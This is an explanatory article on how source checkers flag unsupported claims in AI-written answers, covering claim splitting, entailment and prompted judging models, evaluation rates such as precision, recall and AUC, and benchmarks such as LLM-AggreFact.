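# Models that check AI answers against sources: how they work, what their AUC scores mean and where they fail

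## What a source checker does

A source checker is a program that compares an AI-written answer with one or more documents and marks the statements that the documents do not support. Developers use source checkers in systems that answer questions from a collection of documents, because language models still add details that the documents lack.

Take an invented leaflet as the source:

> The Marlow Street library opened in 1931. It closed for repairs in 2019 and reopened two years later with 40,000 books.

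A user asks about the library, and a model answers:

> The Marlow Street library opened in 1931. It reopened in 2020 after repairs. It has a reading room for children.

This answer makes three claims, meaning statements that a reader could check one at a time. The leaflet supports the opening year, contradicts the reopening date, since two years after 2019 is 2021, and contains nothing about a reading room. The checker gives each claim a score that rises with the likelihood that the claim is unsupported. It might give 0.03 to the opening year, 0.96 to the reopening date and 0.81 to the reading room. If the developer has set a threshold of 0.5, the checker flags the reopening date and the reading room because both score above it.

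"Unsupported" therefore covers both claims that contradict the source and claims that are absent from it, and most research merges the two. *HalluGuard* (2025), which presents a small model for this kind of checking, first separates supported, contradicted and absent claims, then gives the last two a single label. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) likewise sorts statements by whether they are attributable to a document. Merging the categories keeps the task simple, but a user who sees only a flag can't tell whether the answer misreported a date or added a detail missing from the source.

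### Supported and true

A checker tests whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. The Marlow Street library may well have a children's reading room, but the checker is still correct to flag that claim, because the leaflet doesn't support it. If the printer swapped two digits and the library really opened in 1913, the claim about 1931 is false but still passes, because the leaflet supports it.

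Researchers chose this narrow task on purpose. *TRUE* (2022), which compares automatic consistency measures on 11 datasets, requires a text to be faithful to its source, whether or not it is correct about the real world. *TRUE* argues that people can agree much more easily on what follows from a given text than on what is true in general, because their knowledge and beliefs differ.

Both mismatches occur in practice. In *AgenticFinBench*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) gave 230 real financial requests to AI agents and compared each claim in the answers with the agent's trace, the record of everything its tools had returned. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the cost of capital includes both lenders' interest and the return that equity investors demand, but the claim had no support in the trace because no tool had returned a definition. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported that inflation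 averaged roughly 3% between 1915 and 1970. The trace supported this claim because the agent had retrieved reading notes with that figure, but the book the notes were based on puts the average at about 2.5% and uses 3% as an assumption about the future.

True but unsupported claims are common. Zhou and colleagues had an auditing model look for outside evidence on every claim that the trace did not support. Across 18 combinations of a model with its surrounding software, the auditing model judged 43% to 91% of those claims true. Treating every flagged claim as false would therefore have been wrong at least four times in ten. On a sample of such claims, the auditing model's verdicts matched expert labels about 92% of the time.

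Researchers use the word "hallucination" for both unsupported statements and false ones. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes reserving it for output that conflicts with the model's input or training data. In one example, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the document, the games took place. A model that answers "Paris" has hallucinated, even though the games did take place there. A model whose training data stops before 2024 may name Tokyo as the most recent host of the Summer Olympics, which is wrong but isn't a hallucination under this definition. Zhou and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which a claim must both lack support in the trace and conflict with outside evidence.

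*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) formally distinguishes two criteria for hallucination. Under a faithfulness criterion, an answer counts as hallucinated if it contains any claim that the reference text does not entail. Under a factual-correctness criterion, it counts only if it contains a claim that the reference contradicts, or a specific claim that is false. Both criteria accept a correct answer with nothing added, and both reject a wrong answer that contradicts the reference or a correct answer with a false detail added. A correct answer with an added true detail that the reference does not entail counts as hallucinated only under the faithfulness criterion.

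In one test, a language model applying a faithfulness criterion labelled 52.9% of factually correct answers as hallucinated. After the researchers cut the added details from the answers, the figure fell to 23.2%. Most of those labels were mistakes if the tool is meant to find falsehoods, but many were correct if it is meant to keep answers to what a source says.

### From answer to flag

A full checker works in five stages. The system that Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built at Leiden University has all of them. (Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means that a program fetches documents first and the model then writes its answer from them.)

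1. Split the answer into claims. The Leiden system does this with fixed rules; many others prompt a language model to do it.
2. Find the evidence. The system matches each claim to a passage of the source by word overlap, giving rarer words more weight.
3. Score each claim. A judging model, here a general language model with 32 billion parameters, receives the claim and the source. The system takes the probabilities the model assigns to the words "Yes" and "No" and computes P(support) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). One minus this number is a score in the sense used above. Some developers train small models for this stage instead of prompting large ones.
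4. Apply the threshold. A claim stays if P(support) is at least 0.50, and otherwise receives a flag.
5. Act on the flags. The researchers compared deleting a flagged claim, replacing it with a passage from the source, and having another model rewrite it.

One of their cases shows how much the last stage affects the final answer. The original answer contained the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source gave the possible prison term but no arrest date, and the claim's P(support) was 0.00. Deleting the claim removed the correct prison term along with the invented date. Replacing it produced "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison", and rewriting it produced "She could face 15 years in prison." Before accepting any new wording, the system checked it for numbers, dates and names absent from the source and ran the judging model again.

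Other designs add steps or leave some out. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a pipeline that ends with a verdict and a written justification, and leaves the user to decide how to respond. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) describes a system that splits an answer into claims, then labels each claim as a fact about the guideline or a fact about the patient. It retrieves the five closest guideline passages only for the guideline facts. Without the labels, the system could flag a patient's age just because no guideline mentions it.

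Some detectors don't use a source. They either generate several answers to the same question and measure how much the answers agree, or estimate the generating model's uncertainty from its output probabilities or internal activity. These methods can run without a document, but as Masimov and colleagues point out, only checking against external evidence links an error to the text it conflicts with.

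### Where developers use checkers

The most direct use of a source checker is to filter answers. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, offers a grounding check for summaries, paraphrases and answers to questions (*Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*). The developer sets a threshold and chooses whether to block the content and show a fixed message, or let it through and only record the detection (*GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*). Google Cloud's equivalent tool returns a support score between 0 and 1 for the whole answer, along with citations for its claims (*Check grounding with RAG*). It treats a claim that the source only partly supports as not grounded. Google's score rises with support, the opposite of the scores in the library example.

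Researchers also use checkers to measure how often AI answers make unsupported claims, and the result can depend on which checker they use. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, ran two checkers over the same 2,000 claims. MiniCheck, a model trained for the task, flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported by any of the evidence, while a general language model prompted as a judge flagged 11.0%. Both flagged the same 8.7%, and at least one flagged 31.1%. The audit treats neither rate as the true one and relies more on comparisons between topics, since claims about finance had the highest unsupported rate under both checkers.

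A third group of developers uses the verdicts in training, where the score can serve as a reward for output with more supported claims. Seo and colleagues note that large models cost too much to compute rewards over so many examples, which is one reason for building small judging models. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses a MiniCheck model with seven billion parameters while training another model to split answers into claims. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of how to fine-tune models without teaching them to invent facts, uses the same checking pipeline to help build the training data and to grade the finished models. Reusing the pipeline saves work, but a consistent error in it would affect the training and go undetected in the evaluation.

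### Four outcomes, four rates

To judge a checker, researchers need labels from people who have compared the answers with the source themselves. Comparing those labels with the checker's flags gives four possible outcomes. A "positive" here is an unsupported claim, because that is what the checker looks for, just as a positive medical test indicates disease. The counts come from Mulakkayala and colleagues, who compared their checker's flags with human annotations on 6,921 claims.

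| | Source does not support the claim | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | True positive (TP): error caught, 1,035 | False positive (FP): false alarm, 1,549 |
| Checker passes it | False negative (FN): error released, 171 | True negative (TN): correct claim passed, 4,166 |

Four rates follow from these cells.

| Rate | In words | Formula | Leiden checker |
|---|---|---|---|
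| Recall (true positive rate) | Share of unsupported claims that the checker flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 1,035 / 1,206 = 85.8% |
| False positive rate | Share of supported claims that the checker flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 1,549 / 5,715 = 27.1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged claims that are in fact unsupported | TP / (TP + FP) | 1,035 / 2,584 = 40.1% |
| Base rate | Share of all checked claims that are unsupported | (TP + FN) / all claims | 1,206 / 6,921 = 17.4% |

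The checker caught six of every seven unsupported claims, but most of its flags were false alarms. Supported claims outnumbered unsupported ones by almost five to one, so even a modest false positive rate produced more false alarms than there were errors to catch. The share of unsupported claims depends on the material, not the checker, and it was probably higher than usual here because an earlier detector had picked out 916 suspicious answers from 2,700, and only those went through the claim-by-claim check.

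Recall, precision and the false positive rate also depend on the threshold. If the researchers had flagged only claims with P(support) below 0.10, the checker would have caught 952 errors instead of 1,035 and raised 1,098 false alarms instead of 1,549. Papers on checkers most often report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which combines recall and the false positive rate over all possible thresholds.

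*GANDR* (2026), which presents a claim checker for legal answers, also treats the problem claim as the positive. Two annotators with legal training labelled a sample of 148 assertions without seeing the tool's verdicts. Against their labels, the tool's recall was 87.5%, close to the Leiden figure, and its precision was 80.2%, twice the Leiden figure. The difference in precision doesn't establish that the legal tool is twice as good, because precision rises and falls with the base rate. The researchers used a stratified sample, drawing set numbers of assertions from different groups, so its base rate may not match that of ordinary use. The recall is an upper limit because the annotators worked from the tool's own list of claims, so a statement lost in the splitting stage could not count as a miss.

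Many papers treat the *supported* claim as the positive. *FactCG* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, labels a claim 1 if a generic reader would agree that "According to doc, c is true", and 0 otherwise. Its model's score is the model's confidence that the document supports the claim. Under this convention, a false positive is an unsupported claim that the checker lets through, whereas under the opposite convention it is a supported claim that the checker flags. Every rate changes meaning with the convention, as the Leiden counts show when calculated both ways.

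| | Positive = unsupported claim | Positive = supported claim |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 1,549 false alarms | 171 released errors |
| Recall | 85.8% | 72.9% |
| False positive rate | 27.1% | 14.2% |
| Precision | 40.1% | 96.1% |

Both columns use the same checker, threshold and claims, yet precision is 96% in one and 40% in the other. A reader therefore has to find out which kind of claim a paper labels 1 before comparing its figures with those of other papers. *TRUE* notes that AUC, by contrast, is the same whether the task is to detect inconsistent texts or consistent ones, provided that the direction of the score is reversed along with the labels.

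## Splitting an answer into claims and combining the verdicts

Every rate in the tables above counts claims, so each depends on how the checker divides an answer. Take the Leiden sentence about the arrest, with two invented sentences before it:

> Dana Reyes founded the charity. Her story is a sad one. She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison.

### From sentences to claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a splitter called Claimify. It takes each sentence, along with the sentences around it and the user's question, and prompts a language model in stages.

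1. Select. The model drops sentences with nothing to check, such as "Her story is a sad one." If a sentence mixes fact and opinion, the model keeps only the fact.
2. Restore the context. "She" becomes "Dana Reyes", and March 26 gets a year if the surrounding text gives one. If readers would probably disagree about what a sentence means, Claimify discards it.
3. Split. The last sentence becomes "Dana Reyes was arrested on March 26" and "Dana Reyes could face 15 years in prison."

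The judging model can now flag the unsupported arrest date and pass the prison term, whereas the Leiden system treated them as one claim and flagged both. A compound claim can also wrongly pass because the evidence supports one part of it, which *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* found repeatedly in its error analysis.

Splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York yields one claim per state, but could be split further, down to "California exists." *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), a study of retrieval from conflicting documents, sets a limit by splitting a conjunction when its parts could receive different verdicts and keeping every date, quantity, negation and time limit. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT often split sentences as far as human annotators did, producing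 the same number of claims for 211 of 277 sentences and more for 48 of the other 66.

Splitters seldom misstate the answer. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors read 410 extracted claims and found one that misreported the original text. Another 13 were accurate but made no sense on their own.

### FActScore and SAFE

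The usual starting point for this method is *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. Annotators revised a machine-made list of "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and a separate group checked every fact against Wikipedia. Biographies averaged 26 to 41 facts, depending on the system. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single verdict per sentence would not have shown which facts were supported.

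A biography's FActScore is the share of its facts that the source supports:

FActScore = supported facts / all facts

The average score was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. These averages exclude prompts for which a system didn't write a biography.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version with an error rate below 2%. That rate is the difference between the average automatic and human scores, not the share of wrong verdicts. It is a poor guide to how well a checker flags individual claims, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. ChatGPT, for example, judged individual facts better than a combination of methods built on a small LLaMA model. But most of ChatGPT's mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, so it overestimated InstructGPT's score by five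 points, while the LLaMA combination was off by 1.4.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds on FActScore's splitting prompt. It adds a separate step that replaces pronouns and vague references, and it searches Google for evidence on each claim. Metropolitansky and Larson reused SAFE's judging prompt because its verdicts had agreed strongly with human annotators' verdicts.

SAFE also takes into account how many facts an answer gives. An answer with only two facts gets a perfect FActScore if both are supported. SAFE therefore sets a target number of facts, K, and computes F1@K, the harmonic mean of the share of facts supported and the share of the target reached by supported facts. A harmonic mean stays low if either number is low. With K = 20, an answer with two facts, both supported, scores 0.18, while an answer with 15 supported facts out of 20 scores 0.75. *TriQua* (Liu,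 Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) calls the choice of K subjective and measures only the share of facts supported.

Later splitters differ most in which sentences they extract claims from. Metropolitansky and Larson, who developed the splitter Claimify, compared it with others on answers from Microsoft Copilot, using human labels for which sentences contained a factual claim. SAFE's splitter extracted claims from more than 93% of the sentences that had none. VeriScore, a 2024 system built to extract only verifiable claims, almost never extracted claims from such sentences, but it skipped about a third of the sentences that did contain facts. Claimify extracted claims from 12% of the sentences without facts and skipped 6% of those with them, but this was its developers' own test on a single dataset. Skipping a factual sentence is the more dangerous error in a source checker, because the user receives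 that sentence unchecked and without a warning.

### How splitting goes wrong

A claim can lose its conditions when an answer is split. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. One splitter turns this into "France has a population of 64.5 million" and puts the conditions in separate claims. A source that counts the overseas departments would then seem to contradict a correct statement. But if one claim keeps all the conditions, a single wrong year makes the whole claim unsupported. TriQua instead attaches each condition to the core claim as a separate label, so the judging model can mark the year wrong and the population right.

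Metropolitansky and Larson measured how often missing context changes the verdict. For each claim, they wrote a version with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both the original and this version, and compared the verdicts. Across four splitters and two search engines, the verdicts differed for roughly 12% to 13% of claims. Context matters less when the checker already has the right document. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the judging model of that name, found no gain from restoring context on a benchmark that supplies the documents, perhaps because the document makes clear who a pronoun such as "she" refers to.

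Other claims are too vague to check. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) includes an answer about the Sukhoi Su-57 fighter, which FActScore's splitter broke into pieces such as "One factor is its performance in combat situations." That piece doesn't identify the aircraft or what the factor affects. VeriScore's splitter avoided the vague pieces by leaving out that part of the answer.

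An error can also lie in how claims relate to each other, and checking each claim separately will miss it. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) rewrote summaries of novels and television episodes to present the same events in a misleading order. In one example, a man is violent before a breakup, and the woman later goes out with someone else. The altered version puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence. FActScore, running on GPT-4o mini, separated true summaries from altered ones with an AUC of 50.5%, which is chance. The same model reached 64.2% when it read each summary whole. That is still poor, but splitting the summaries into claims had removed nearly all of the model's ability to tell them apart.

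Trivial claims distort an average score. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) deliberately split facts about a poetry collection called *The String* into claims as trivial as "String exists." An answer with one supported and one unsupported claim scores 50%. Adding three trivial true claims raises the score to 80%, even though the error is still there. Repetition has a similar effect, so TriQua counts a repeated piece of information only once.

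### Whether splitting improves accuracy

The evidence on whether splitting helps is mixed, and much of the difference comes from the judging model. *MiniCheck* split sentences into two to four claims each and counted a sentence as supported only if every claim was. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims caught and the share of supported claims passed, rose by 0.3 points for GPT-4 and fell by 1.4 for the paper's best small model. The extra checks made the process two to four times as expensive.

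Hu and colleagues varied the splitter, the judging model and the length of the text. These are some of their balanced accuracies, in per cent:

| Text and judging model | Not split | FActScore's splitter | VeriScore's splitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims, AlignScore | 54.8 | 56.9 | 52.2 |
| Single claims, MiniCheck | 80.0 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| Whole answers, MiniCheck | 56.8 | 56.3 | 59.0 |
| Whole answers, GPT-4o mini | 65.3 | 57.9 | 67.3 |

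They explain the pattern as a trade-off. Let A(k) be the judging model's accuracy on text of complexity k. Without splitting, the checker's accuracy is roughly A(k_whole) × (1 − e), where e is the chance of an error in finding evidence. With splitting, it is A(k_part) × (1 − E), where E includes splitting errors and the evidence errors of every part. A weak judging model gains a lot from simpler claims, but a strong one handles the whole text nearly as well, so the larger E can outweigh its gain. The researchers did not measure E directly, but one of their tests suggests that bad splits cause much of the loss. When they had a model review and correct FActScore's splits, the 57.9% in the last row rose to 67.0%. However, *CREDENCE* (2026), a study of claim splitting, notes that a model can create new compound claims while fixing old ones.

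Lu and colleagues adapted the splitter to the judging model. They found that each judging model was most confident at a different claim size. They then trained a small program to decide when to split claims further, rewarding it when the judging model's confidence rose. This method improved accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points over existing splitters.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, trace the inconsistent results to how evidence is matched to the parts of a claim. They used 399 complex rumours from Twitter, with evidence that annotators had marked for each part. When Qwen3-14B judged each rumour whole, its F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over true and false rumours) was 0.56. F1 rose to 0.63 when the model was given each part with its own evidence and correct label. In practice,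 a checker doesn't have correct labels. With labels the model had predicted itself, F1 was 0.60 with matched evidence and 0.43 when all the evidence was repeated after every part, well below the score without splitting.

Most of these judging models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. If Hu and colleagues' explanation holds, splitting an answer into claims improves accuracy even less with newer judging models. The more lasting reason to split is that it shows the user which claim failed the check.

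### From claim verdicts to an answer verdict

Many systems also need one verdict for the whole answer, for instance to decide whether to block it. The strictest rule flags an answer if any claim is flagged, which is the same as applying the threshold to the worst claim score. *EvoTrustRAG* uses this rule, which suits cases where one false statement makes an answer unusable. An average across claims suits comparisons between AI systems, but it can hide one serious error among many correct details.

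Hu and colleagues used the harmonic mean of the support probabilities instead of the worst score, because a single mistake by the judging model can decide the result under the worst-score rule. The table compares the rules on two invented answers with eight claims each. In both answers, seven claims have a support probability of 0.95. The eighth claim is clearly unsupported in one answer and doubtful in the other.

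| Rule | Eighth claim at 0.05 | Eighth claim at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Geometric mean | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Worst score | 0.05 | 0.30 |

A checker that flags answers scoring below 0.5 would pass both answers if it used the ordinary average or the geometric mean. It would flag both if it used the lowest claim score, and only the one with the clearly unsupported claim if it used the harmonic mean.

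*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes a system that scores each claim by taking the strongest support for it anywhere in the source and subtracting the strongest contradiction. If any claim scores zero or less, the system flags the whole answer. Otherwise, it takes the geometric mean of the claim scores. The system beat similarly small systems on three of four benchmarks, but the benchmarks label only whole answers, so the results don't establish that it flagged the right claims.

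### How false alarms add up

Under the any-flag rule, each additional claim adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose an answer makes eight claims, all supported, and each has an independent 5% chance of being flagged. The chance that all eight pass is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so about 34% of such answers get at least one flag. For a biography with 35 supported claims, the chance of at least one flag is about 83%. To flag only 5% of fully supported eight-claim answers, the developer would need a false positive rate of about 0.6% per claim.

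Real errors are rarely independent, because the claims in an answer share a source, a topic and often a sentence. If a confusing document causes one false alarm, it may cause several. In the extreme case, where either all eight claims get false alarms or none do, only 5% of answers get a flag. For a case in between, suppose one answer in ten has a difficult source and a 32% false alarm rate per claim, while the rest have a 2% rate. The overall rate per claim is still 5%, but about 23% of answers get a flag. The average number of false alarms per answer is 0.4 in all three cases, but dependence concentrates them in fewer answers.

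In the Leiden results, answers averaged 8.7 claims, and the checker flagged 27.1% of supported claims. If those errors were independent, about 94% of fully supported answers of average length would have at least one flag. Mulakkayala and colleagues report that the system edited 83.5% of the answers that annotators had marked clean. Dependence between errors would lower the share in this way, but so would variation in answer length, since short answers have fewer chances of a false alarm.

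False alarms on individual claims also inflate recall for whole answers. Suppose an answer has one unsupported claim, which the checker catches 80% of the time, and seven supported claims, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrongly flagged. The checker flags this answer 86% of the time, but in six of those 86 percentage points it has missed the unsupported claim and flagged at least one supported claim instead.

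### Why claim-level and answer-level AUC differ

A claim-level AUC is the chance that a random unsupported claim scores higher than a random supported one. An answer-level AUC compares a random answer containing an error with a random answer without one, so it also depends on how the claim scores are combined and how many claims each answer makes.

Even when the claim-level AUC is 1, the answer-level AUC can be anywhere from 1 to 0, depending on how the claim scores are combined. For example, suppose higher scores mean a claim is more likely to be unsupported. A faulty answer has one unsupported claim that scores 0.9 and two supported claims that score 0.1 each, while a clean answer has three supported claims that score 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5. The claim-level AUC is 1 because the unsupported claim scores higher than every supported one. If each answer is given its highest claim score, the faulty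 answer gets 0.9 and the clean one 0.5, so the answer-level AUC is also 1. If the claim scores are averaged, the faulty answer gets 0.37 and the clean one 0.43, so the answer-level AUC is 0.

The Leiden checker's claim-level AUC of 0.881 is therefore not comparable with the 0.505 that Zheng and colleagues report for FActScore on whole summaries. Even two claim-level AUCs may not be comparable if the splitters differ. Mulakkayala and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if it overlapped any passage annotators had marked, so a compound claim with one wrong date counts as a single unsupported claim. A finer splitter would divide it into one unsupported and one supported claim, which could change the AUC even with the same judging model.

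## How the judging model is built

A judging model takes source text and either a claim or a whole answer, and returns a number. Developers build these models in several quite different ways, and the oldest comes from a task researchers studied long before chatbots.

### Entailment models

An entailment model receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns three probabilities that add up to 1: that the premise entails the hypothesis, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither. In a checker, the source is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. Most checkers merge the last two categories into "unsupported", but a developer can keep them separate to tell the user whether a claim conflicts with the source or is missing from it.

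Early entailment models learned from short texts and coped badly with long documents. SummaC, which Laban and colleagues introduced in 2022 for checking summaries, gets around this by comparing single sentences. It runs the entailment model on every pair of a source sentence and an answer sentence, keeps the best match for each answer sentence, and averages the results:

support(answer) = average over answer sentences i of [ max over source sentences j of P(j entails i) ]

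With invented probabilities, the library answer from the first section would come out like this:

| Claim | "…opened in 1931" | "It closed for repairs in 2019 and reopened two years later…" | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1931 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Reopened in 2020 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Has a children's reading room | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The best-match scores average 0.40. A checker that flags individual claims subtracts each best-match score from 1 instead of averaging them, which gives the claims scores of 0.03, 0.96 and 0.81. The best match also shows the user which source sentence to look at.

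The rule fails when the support is spread over two sentences. The leaflet supports the claim "The library closed for repairs 88 years after it opened", but one sentence gives the year it opened and the next gives the year it closed, so neither entails the claim alone. Comparing every pair is also slow. *MiniCheck* put the cost of checking about 13,000 claims at $0.85 with SummaC, whose model has 60 million parameters. The same job cost $0.20 with AlignScore, a 2023 model almost six times as large that reads the source in longer passages.

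Entailment models are still in use. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) introduced errors into answers and measured how closely different factuality scores tracked the amount of error. One setup used an open-weight language model to split the answer into sentences and an entailment model to judge them. The paper recommends this setup as an alternative to a pipeline that runs on GPT-4o mini.

### Small models trained on synthetic errors

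Training on entailment data alone did not produce strong checkers. *MiniCheck* reports a balanced accuracy of only 61.0% for an entailment model with 11 billion parameters, compared with 70.4% for AlignScore, which has 355 million. The researchers thought existing models struggled when a claim contained several facts or when a fact depended on several sentences, so they used two procedures to generate training examples with both difficulties.

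The first procedure starts from a claim that a person wrote and generates documents for it. An invented example of such a claim is "Ana Ruiz won the race at 30 and gave the prize to her school."

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into two facts, one about her age at the win and one about the prize.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the age, these could be "Ana Ruiz was born in May 1990" and "She won the race in June 2020."
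3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all the sentences in its own words but doesn't draw the conclusion. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one sentence left out, such as the date of birth. If a further check by GPT-4 confirms that the remaining information doesn't establish her age, this document goes into the training data as one that does not support the claim.
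5. The researchers also pair the documents with shorter claims made from some of the facts. The document without the date of birth still supports "Ana Ruiz gave the prize to her school."

The same claim therefore appears with two nearly identical documents, one that supports it and one that doesn't, so a model can't learn the right labels from the wording of the claim alone.

The second procedure starts from a real document, because generated documents may differ from those a checker meets in use.

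1. The researchers cut the document into three parts, and GPT-4 summarises each part in one sentence. They assume that each part supports its own summary.
2. They split each summary into facts and combine the facts into claims of different lengths.
3. They remove one sentence at a time from the part and check which facts still follow from the rest. If any fact in a claim no longer follows, they label the claim unsupported.
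4. They compare each claim with the other two parts of the document, which may support it less directly or not at all.

Both procedures make claims unsupported mainly by removing evidence rather than by changing details in the claims. Examples of outright contradiction come from ANLI, an entailment dataset. The researchers combined their own 14,000 examples with 21,000 ANLI examples that earlier models had got wrong.

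The best resulting model, a version of Google's Flan-T5 with 770 million parameters, takes a document and a sentence and returns a score for how well the document supports the sentence. If there are several documents, the highest score counts. In 2024 its balanced accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with this model and $107 with GPT-4. The best evidence that the synthetic data helped is that AlignScore's balanced accuracy rose from 70.4% to 72.7% after further training on only the 14,000 new examples.

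A MiniCheck model outputs a score without an explanation. If a user needs to find the error in a flagged sentence, the researchers suggest splitting the sentence and checking each piece. Bespoke Labs, an AI company, later trained a version with seven billion parameters on data from the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The company's *Bespoke MiniCheck* reports that this version has a balanced accuracy of 77.4% and responds in about 200 milliseconds on one modern graphics processor (GPU).

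### The LLM-AggreFact benchmark

Those accuracy figures come from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that *MiniCheck* introduced by combining 10 datasets of claims that people had checked against documents and labelled. Its maintainers later added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, and opened a public ranking. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes the ranking. The table shows the test set's contents and the scores of nimble-v4-max, which had the highest published average on 15 November 2026. Its figures come from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026).

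| Dataset | Where the claims come from | Claims | Unsupported | Balanced accuracy, nimble-v4-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries, several sentences long | 558 | 10% | 67.6% |
| AggreFact-XSum | News summaries, one sentence long | 558 | 49% | 78.6% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | 726 | 24% | 73.3% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Summaries of meetings | 772 | 19% | 82.4% |
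| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences with citations | 358 | 69% | 87.1% |
| REVEAL | AI answers to questions | 1,710 | 77% | 89.0% |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 1,088 | 27% | 75.9% |
| FactCheck-GPT | AI answers, already split into claims | 1,566 | 76% | 80.2% |
| ExpertQA | AI answers to experts' questions | 3,702 | 20% | 60.4% |
| LFQA | Long AI answers to questions | 1,911 | 41% | 89.0% |
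| RAGTruth | AI answers and summaries based on supplied text | 16,371 | 8% | 90.5% |

The leaderboard gives each dataset equal weight, so RAGTruth contains 56% of the claims but counts for only an eleventh of the average. In AggreFact-CNN, the 57 unsupported claims determine half of the dataset's score.

Progress on this benchmark has been slow. On the original 10 datasets, nimble-v4-max averages just over 78%, about three points more than GPT-4 did in 2024. On ExpertQA, GPT-4 scored 59.2% and nimble-v4-max scores 60.4%. Problems with the labels may explain that small gain over two years as much as the models' limits do.

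### Prompted general models

A general language model can act as the judging model without further training. The developer gives it a prompt containing instructions, the source and the claim, and asks for "Yes" or "No". Before answering, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The Leiden system calculates P(support) from only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.12 and "No" 0.72, with the remaining 0.16 spread over other tokens. Then P(support) is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.72), or 0.14, and the claim's score is 1 − 0.14, or 0.86. Dividing by the sum excludes the other tokens, which could otherwise make P(support) low even when "Yes" is more probable than "No".

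This calculation only works if the provider reveals the token probabilities. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports that OpenAI's interface rejects requests for them for GPT-6 Astra. A developer can then use the verdict alone, which gives no threshold to adjust, or ask the model to state how confident it is. A stated confidence of 85% is generated text and may not match the probabilities behind the verdict, so the paper does not put stated confidence in the same table as actual probabilities. If the model usually states 90% or 95%, many claims will also have the same score, and no threshold can separate them.

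*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* presents FaithJudge, a system from the AI company Vectara that includes human-annotated examples of unsupported text in the judging model's prompt. The paper reports that these examples substantially improve detection.

A prompted model can also generate an explanation of what is wrong with a claim, for instance that the source gives no arrest date. But this takes more time and money, and the explanation helps only if the verdict is right. Even one-word verdicts are expensive at scale. Do Rosario and Atef calculated that GPT-6 Astra costs $8.93 per thousand claims.

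### Decision models

In September 2026, the company TypeSafe AI released Jev, the first of what are now called decision models. Willison (2026) explains in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* that Jev accepts text like any language model but returns only numbers. A developer sends a document with one or more questions, each with a fixed set of answers, and gets back a probability for every answer. Because Jev handles the questions in parallel, a checker can send all the claims in an AI answer at once.

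TypeSafe trains Jev with reinforcement learning to make its probabilities match how often it is right. Other decision models start from an ordinary language model. For example, Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-Nimble-9B-v3* describes an earlier version of the current leader as a small add-on to Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B.

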